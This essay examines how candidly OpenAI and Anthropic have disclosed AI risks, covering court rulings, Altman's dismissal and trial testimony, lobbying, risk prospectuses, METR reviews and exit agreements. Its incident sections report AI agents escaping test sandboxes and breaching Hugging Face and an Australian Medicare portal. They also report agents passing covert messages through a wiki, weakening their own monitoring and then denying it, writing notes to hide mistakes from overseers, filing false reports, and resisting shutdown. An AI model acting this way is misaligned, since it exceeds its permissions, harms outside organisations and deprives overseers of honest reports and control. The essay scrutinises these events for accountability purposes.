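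On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and that they had no real basis for fearing sabotage. She noted that the government was by then discussing working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive settings. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

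Lin's ruling supports the memo's claim that officials were punishing Anthropic for more than a contract dispute. However, she based the ruling on the company's criticism of the government, whereas Amodei had put political donations first among the reasons.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting regulation. He also accepted that Claude posed a risk, because the restrictions Anthropic trains into it had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic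 had worked to fix the problem.

The two courts disagree less about Claude than they seem to. Lin argued that Anthropic could not interfere with a model the military was already running, while Katsas argued that a model can refuse an order because of how its maker trained it months earlier. Both can be true. Katsas's point also applies to OpenAI, since Altman had assured his staff that the government would not force a model to do something it refused.

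Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

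## What OpenAI told its board, lawmakers and the public about its safety record

Altman could sincerely misjudge how well a contract would restrain the Pentagon. Honest mistakes are harder to make about whether a model went through a safety review or what day a security team discovered a break-in, because the answers are in a company's files. OpenAI has had to give such answers to its directors, to lawmakers and to the public.

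### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications", a phrase also quoted in Field's *Mira Murati's deposition reveals new details about Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI*. The board controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit, and its outside directors depended on Altman for information about what was happening inside the company. The board gave no examples in its announcement, so nobody else could judge whether it was right. Employees protested, and Altman returned within five days.

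Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The first example is weaker, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and few people there expected it to matter much.

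Toner's complaint about safety processes is more serious, and Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, gives details. In late 2022, Altman told directors that an internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and the directors heard about it from an employee in a hallway. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the release in India among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

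After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm blamed a breakdown in trust. It concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, cited the review in reply to Toner. But the findings are compatible with her account, because directors can dismiss a chief executive for giving them unreliable information about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers assessed her examples.

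### Sworn testimony in 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which had already made Altman's emails from 2015 public, went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's non-profit mission. Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty, and several of the people who had worked most closely with him testified about it.

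Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the most specific evidence. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no". Like Toner's example, hers concerns whether a model had been through the required review, which OpenAI's lawyers could confirm or deny.

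Murati's testimony doesn't prove that Altman lied, because he may have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. She also now runs a rival AI company. But she was under oath, and she was hardly on Musk's side. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives and said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

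Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors voted to remove Altman. His evidence overlaps with Murati's, since he had said in an earlier deposition that much of the material he gave the board came from her. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

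Altman denied deceiving anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he said he felt bad about "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar.

Some of the harshest phrases in reports of the trial come from Molo's questions, and the judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. Molo told Altman that Sutskever had accused him of "a pattern of lying" and that the former director Tasha McCauley had described a "toxic culture of lying". Altman disputed how Molo described the testimony and said he was not aware of McCauley's accusation "in those words".

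OpenAI's best witness on safety was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member. He said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, and that in his experience the company had not put profit first. But he joined the board in August 2024, so he could not say what Altman had told directors in 2022 and 2023.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had been honest with his board, so the verdict is not a finding that he was.

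### Calls for regulation and lobbying against it

A month after Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict requirements for testing and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically classify them as high risk. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views.

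The two positions are compatible. Altman wanted Congress to license future models far more powerful than GPT-3, and one can reasonably argue that the danger of a general tool depends on how people use it. Still, a senator who heard him that May would have been surprised to learn that his company had been asking another government for lighter rules. If he had mentioned it, the senators could have asked which rules he would accept.

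In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government. When the Trump administration asked for suggestions in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that federal policy override state AI laws, but it suggested a voluntary partnership between companies and the government rather than a binding federal law.

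OpenAI made both arguments in public, but Altman's general support for regulation reached far more people than Kwon's letter or a submission to the White House. Similarly, ExxonMobil's advertisements reached more people than its scientific papers.

Brockman's political spending went further than the company's lobbying. He was one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund has opposed candidates who favour strict state AI rules, starting with Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump. He gave the money in his own name, and an executive is entitled to disagree with his chief executive, but the donations are still evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want from lawmakers.

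Anthropic's record is closer to its public statements, though it has not supported regulation without reservation. It pressed for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower California law, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI regulation.

Altman again called for regulation in September 2026, and OpenAI's representatives asked for independent auditors to check the leading companies' work if the government would not regulate them, ABC News reports. These calls are harder to dismiss as empty talk because Trump had called the risk a hoax and OpenAI had little to gain from contradicting him. The timing was still awkward for OpenAI, which had spent the summer explaining what its own models had done.

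### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers. Some of the AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, got stuck and looked for the answers elsewhere. They escaped from the closed test system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI told the public quickly once it understood what had happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they linked it to an attack that Hugging Face had reported four days earlier. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

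In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described its tests as running "in a highly isolated environment". It did not mention that one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, which it disclosed five weeks after the statement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

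The July statement understated what some employees knew, but the people who wrote it may not have known about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says that even the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July were unaware of how the agents had been communicating. If the warnings never reached the people who speak for OpenAI, the statement wasn't a lie, but it reflected a management failure, which is serious in a company that promises to watch its models closely.

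The August report was much more candid. OpenAI admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and that it had not switched on its best monitoring for these tests. It calculated that this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. A company trying to protect itself from lawsuits would not normally volunteer so much. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident earlier that week.

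### When OpenAI knew about the other incidents

A company can disclose an incident late because it didn't notice the incident sooner or because it kept quiet after noticing. Only the second is a lapse in candour, so the table separates the two. The dates come from OpenAI's reports, press coverage and documents presented to the Australian parliament.

| Incident | Happened | OpenAI knew | Disclosed |
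|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before it became public | Early September, by outside researchers |
| Agent reached the internet from a closed test | 26 May | Late May, one team | 26 August |
| Agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency; public by 24 September |
| Model spent someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
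| Agents breached Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Automated grader tried to file false reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |
| Agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring | Before 20 October | By 20 October | 20 October |

OpenAI handled the German wiki incident worst. A group of researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language forum for programmers, and were using it to leave each other messages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the anger over Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared", pointing to earlier technical publications that described agents using the internet in unintended ways.

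That explanation is reasonable for a research team, which learns little from a second example of the same fault, but it is a poor one for the owners of the wiki. OpenAI more or less conceded this in the same statement, writing that its disclosure practices "need to expand" now that misaligned models were affecting the outside world.

Outsiders kept finding more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached a dozen further websites. They had visited one page of Vanderbilt University's site tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log there. OpenAI had acknowledged in July that its agents had used other public services, but it had published details only of the attack on Hugging Face.

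### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare breach has the best-documented timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get private data from one government institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data.

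OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia. The first delay shows how poorly OpenAI was monitoring its agents in June. Only the second counts against its candour, because the agency could have spent those four weeks fixing a security flaw in its website. When OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least a fortnight, but the company had still not told Australia.

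OpenAI eventually emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company wrote that one of its models had got into the server and that there was no evidence the model had seen patients' records. The email was accurate, but a public tip address was an odd place to report a break-in to a government's health system. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

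Australian officials were responsible for some of the remaining delay. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office, and the documents show government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless complained that the company had taken too long. He described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). That same week, Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on the dangers of AI. Three other Australian government systems may also have been affected by the breach.

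### OpenAI's new reporting system

In mid-September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehaved. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Some of the first six reports reflected badly on the company. One model had left notes telling its future self to feel "no obligation to be subservient". Another had written itself instructions to hide mistakes from the people overseeing it, including "Be transparent only if asked."

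By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after repeatedly asking itself whether this was ethical.

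Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened its internal safety monitoring. One of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate these cases among its most severe. That rating may be fair if nothing else went wrong while the monitoring was weakened. But the public knows about the other incidents largely because OpenAI reviewed its models' records, so an agent that can interfere with monitoring also threatens the company's ability to be candid.

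The new system is an improvement. OpenAI published the October case involving the automated grader within ten days, while most earlier cases took months. However, the system is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases to include. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events", and he wanted lawmakers to extend them. If OpenAI supported such a law, it would do much to settle the doubts about its lobbying.

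### Anthropic's reporting of its own incidents

Anthropic reported in late July that its models had also broken out of their test environments, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, and Meta later described a case of its own. Anthropic made its announcement only after the Hugging Face breach was in the news. Like OpenAI, it then had to admit that its incidents had gone further than it first reported. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes and test questions that were too hard or impossible.

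Before that summer, Anthropic had been describing its models' misbehaviour in more detail than OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for an assessment of AI companies in early 2026, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. System cards are the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

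The catalogue listed seven times as many incidents for Anthropic, but it included only those that a company had described in enough detail. The difference is therefore better evidence of how much companies report than of how often their models misbehave. It is still rough evidence, because an AI agent did the searching and may have missed some incidents. Disclosing more than its rivals can hurt a company by making its models look more dangerous, which is a good argument for making all companies report by the same rules.

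### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

His criticism matters more than most because outsiders learn about the safety of OpenAI's models mainly from the reports his team wrote, and he was well placed to know what those reports left out. But a broken culture can mean many things, from exhausted staff to managers who ignore warnings, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a report was false. OpenAI's reply is also inconclusive. The company paused some training in August after the Hugging Face breach, which shows that it can slow down, but not whether its staff could get bad news to senior leaders in May.

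## Written risk disclosures to investors and reviewers

David Robinson's team wrote OpenAI's safety reports mainly for the public. A company seldom faces a legal penalty for leaving a danger out of such a report, but the legal risk is greater if it leaves one out of a document for investors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* that a false or incomplete annual filing can lead to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or even criminal charges. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC took 583 enforcement actions and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. It has fined several companies for misleading claims about AI, and shareholders have sued others for saying too little about the risks of AI.

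### Why a long list of risks is cheap

Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving out a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable investor would have wanted to know about. They can seldom sue over a listed risk that never came true, because it cost them nothing. Lawyers therefore list nearly every risk they can think of.

A prospectus is only partial evidence of what a company's managers believe about risk. Fear of lawsuits discourages the company from hiding a danger, but it doesn't stop the company from listing dangers that its managers privately doubt. The State of AI, a news site, is therefore only half right when it argues that a prospectus is a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong, whereas Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk had no downside for the company and helped it stand out from competitors. Statements about what has already happened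 are better evidence, because they are either true or false.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the IPO prospectus of Facebook, now Meta. The next longest risk section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers. Few people think quantum computers are nearly as dangerous as AI, so the length of a risk section is a poor measure of how worried a company is.

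*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from Elon Musk's SpaceX, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. SpaceX's 38 pages had to cover rockets and satellites as well as Musk's AI company, xAI. But Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, so the shorter section is weak evidence that he fears it less than Amodei does.

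Anthropic's SEC filing discusses extinction in cautious terms. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that "concerns have been raised", inside Anthropic and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot".

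He is right about the wording. An investor can't tell from that sentence who is concerned, how likely they think the disaster is, or whether the chief executive agrees with them. Yet Amodei and Evan Hubinger had already given numerical estimates of the risk in public. The document with the most legal force described the risk more mildly than Anthropic's own leaders had in interviews and posts.

Anthropic was more specific about misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage that says Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including on safety. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how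 aligned they are "may decline as a result". This admission is serious because the company's other assurances about its models depend on those measurements.

According to Mills, Anthropic also stated plainly in the filing that AI models, including its own, had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It admitted that people had already circumvented its safeguards, and that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

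These admissions probably hurt Anthropic more than the sentence about extinction did. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), published six weeks before the filing, one investor said that talk of doom is "what you want" when preparing to sell shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about security failures with financial consequences. Investors who think like Malek would read the page on failed safeguards more carefully than the one on extinction.

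### What was new in the prospectus

Anthropic had already made most of this public. It told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, but it had described three of those incidents in July and the fourth in September. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* had set out in January to "map out the risks" of AI. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which is one reason measurements of alignment could be wrong.

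The passage on insurance appears to be new. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims could then go uncompensated even if a court found the company liable.

Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". That possibility gives its lawyers, and those at any other company considering more openness, a reason to want fewer such statements.

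The most awkward passages for Amodei are about recursive self-improvement, his first reason in September for wanting to slow the industry down. By Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus presents self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei can sincerely want every company to slow down together while refusing to do so alone. But anyone who read only his September essay would have learned much more about the danger of self-improvement than about how heavily Anthropic was relying on it.

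### Harm to people who own no shares

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

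Some of his other examples are unfair to Anthropic. He mentions an algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud in the Netherlands and Kenyan workers who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic text. The Dutch algorithm belonged to the government and the Kenyans' work was for OpenAI, so Anthropic had little reason to tell its investors about either. Overreliance and deskilling are better examples, since a doctor or programmer who relies on Claude could suffer from both.

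Chakravorti's criticism applies less to Anthropic than to prospectuses in general, because securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors. A prospectus needn't mention a harm that falls entirely on other people and that nobody will ever sue over. Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement", which would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says these reports have so far described its efforts but not their results.

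### What Anthropic's risk report claimed

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models every few months, and shows a fuller version to outside reviewers. The August 2026 report has 186 pages and covers models that Anthropic had not released, including Model 2, which its staff were using heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

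In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour. It says its safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder misalignment, but would be only "somewhat likely" to help if it had missed the severe kind.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed this argument in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would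 detect a higher risk if there were one.

Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, or one in 40.

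The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, because details of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But it could have described the weakness in general terms, as the reviewers did. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

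### How much faster AI makes Anthropic's research

The August report provides an even better comparison because its public and private versions differ in wording on the same question. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of its progress as a warning sign that AI may be starting to improve itself dangerously fast. In the public version, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

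The difference is small. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic had also told the public that it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that its best tests had become too easy for its models and could no longer measure further progress.

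Even so, "not yet" suggests that the threshold lay ahead, while Anthropic privately thought it might already have crossed it. This is a mild understatement, and the two statements come closer than almost any other pair about AI risk to being the same claim by the same speaker in the same period. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February, writing in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

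METR had unusually good access for its November work but couldn't pass on much of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a sincere safety concern, since giving rivals the information might speed up the race. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more. Anthropic did not restrict METR's conclusions, so outsiders can still read those.

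*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are good reasons to want a reviewer with legal powers. But METR's closeness to Anthropic has not made it a mouthpiece, since it has published several conclusions that were unwelcome to the company.

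### Dangers that Anthropic had not noticed

A reviewer also depends on the company knowing what its models have done. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

An early version of the same model had gained access to an outside organisation's system in January, during a test that Anthropic wrongly believed was offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed the incident, and staff found it in August only because they were gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. Knowing about the January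 incident might not have changed METR's verdict in March, since it happened in a test and before the model's release, but the absence of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched the records thoroughly.

In February, Anthropic wrongly assessed its protection against biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters meant to block help with such weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and revised its assessment. The February error was not a lapse in candour, because the company had not yet noticed that the filters were off.

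### What other large companies disclose

Most large companies disclose far less about AI than Anthropic does. Saeri and colleagues, from the research group MIT FutureTech, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked each result. A company got credit for recognising that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response, so Anthropic's cautious sentence about extinction would probably have counted.

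Even by that generous standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. This implies a rate of roughly 65% among the companies ranked 101 to 1,000.

Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' documents with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. Almost none of the companies acknowledged three of the risks that the experts considered most severe: AI with dangerous capabilities, a race that sacrifices safety, and the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. Anthropic discussed all three in its prospectus. The study also found that general-purpose AI developers acknowledge discrimination far more often than misalignment, but it did not cover the unlisted frontier labs, so this finding describes only their listed competitors.

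The law may explain that difference better than the companies' beliefs do. Many countries forbid discrimination, and victims can sue an employer or bank whose software treats them unfairly. No comparable body of law covers misalignment, so a company's lawyers have less reason to mention it. Timing may have mattered too, because the researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made headlines by breaking into other organisations' systems.

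Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 American annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The 2024 reports averaged only 2.7 different sentences on AI risk per company. The researchers also closely read 444 such sentences from 50 companies. They found that legal and competitive risks came up most often, and that many disclosures were generic or gave little information about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

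They also found that 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description, while 7% did the reverse. They suggest that companies that don't see AI as central to their business may still see it as a serious risk. That makes sense for a publisher worried about AI copying its books, but other companies may have added a standard paragraph about AI because their competitors had one.

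Stricter disclosure rules might produce better information. Saeri and colleagues point out that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. But companies can measure emissions in tonnes, and there is no agreed unit for the chance of losing control of an AI system. Cybersecurity disclosure may be a closer parallel. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued new guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

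## Agreements that kept staff silent and the laws on speaking out

Risk reports and prospectuses contain only what a company's managers agree to publish, and outsiders learn much of the rest from employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

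Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests in instalments over several years. Once vested, it normally belongs to the employee for good. But the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or signed and broke it. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and even admitting that it existed was a breach.

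This secrecy made it hard for outsiders to interpret a former researcher's silence. She might have had no complaints, or she might have been afraid of losing her shares and unable to say so.

The blogger Hasnain quotes the letter in which OpenAI told departing employees with vested equity that they had to sign a "release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and OpenAI's version also included a promise not to criticise the company. Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

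*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, so Daniel Kokotajlo did not lose the nearly $2 million he had risked by refusing to sign. When he refused, he couldn't have known that OpenAI would back down.

### What Altman said he knew

The day after Piper's article, Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the rest of his statement, in which he said the clause should never have been in any document and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

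Piper then published documents that Altman and other executives had signed. Business Insider dates the one Altman signed to 10 April 2023, 13 months before his statement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. In a leaked message to employees, Kwon said the clause dated from 2019 and his team had noticed it about a month before the message.

Altman's signature shows that he formally approved a power to take back equity. It doesn't prove that he had read the clause or knew that staff were using it to obtain promises of silence, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. In a 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. Only a message from before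 May 2024 in which somebody explained the clause to Altman would settle whether he knew.

If Kwon's team noticed the clause a month before Piper's article, as he admitted, OpenAI had time to tell former employees that their shares were safe. It wrote to them only after she had published, saying that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

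The change came six months after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour. During the debate over his dismissal, former employees who had signed could not publicly support the board's criticism without risking their shares.

### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

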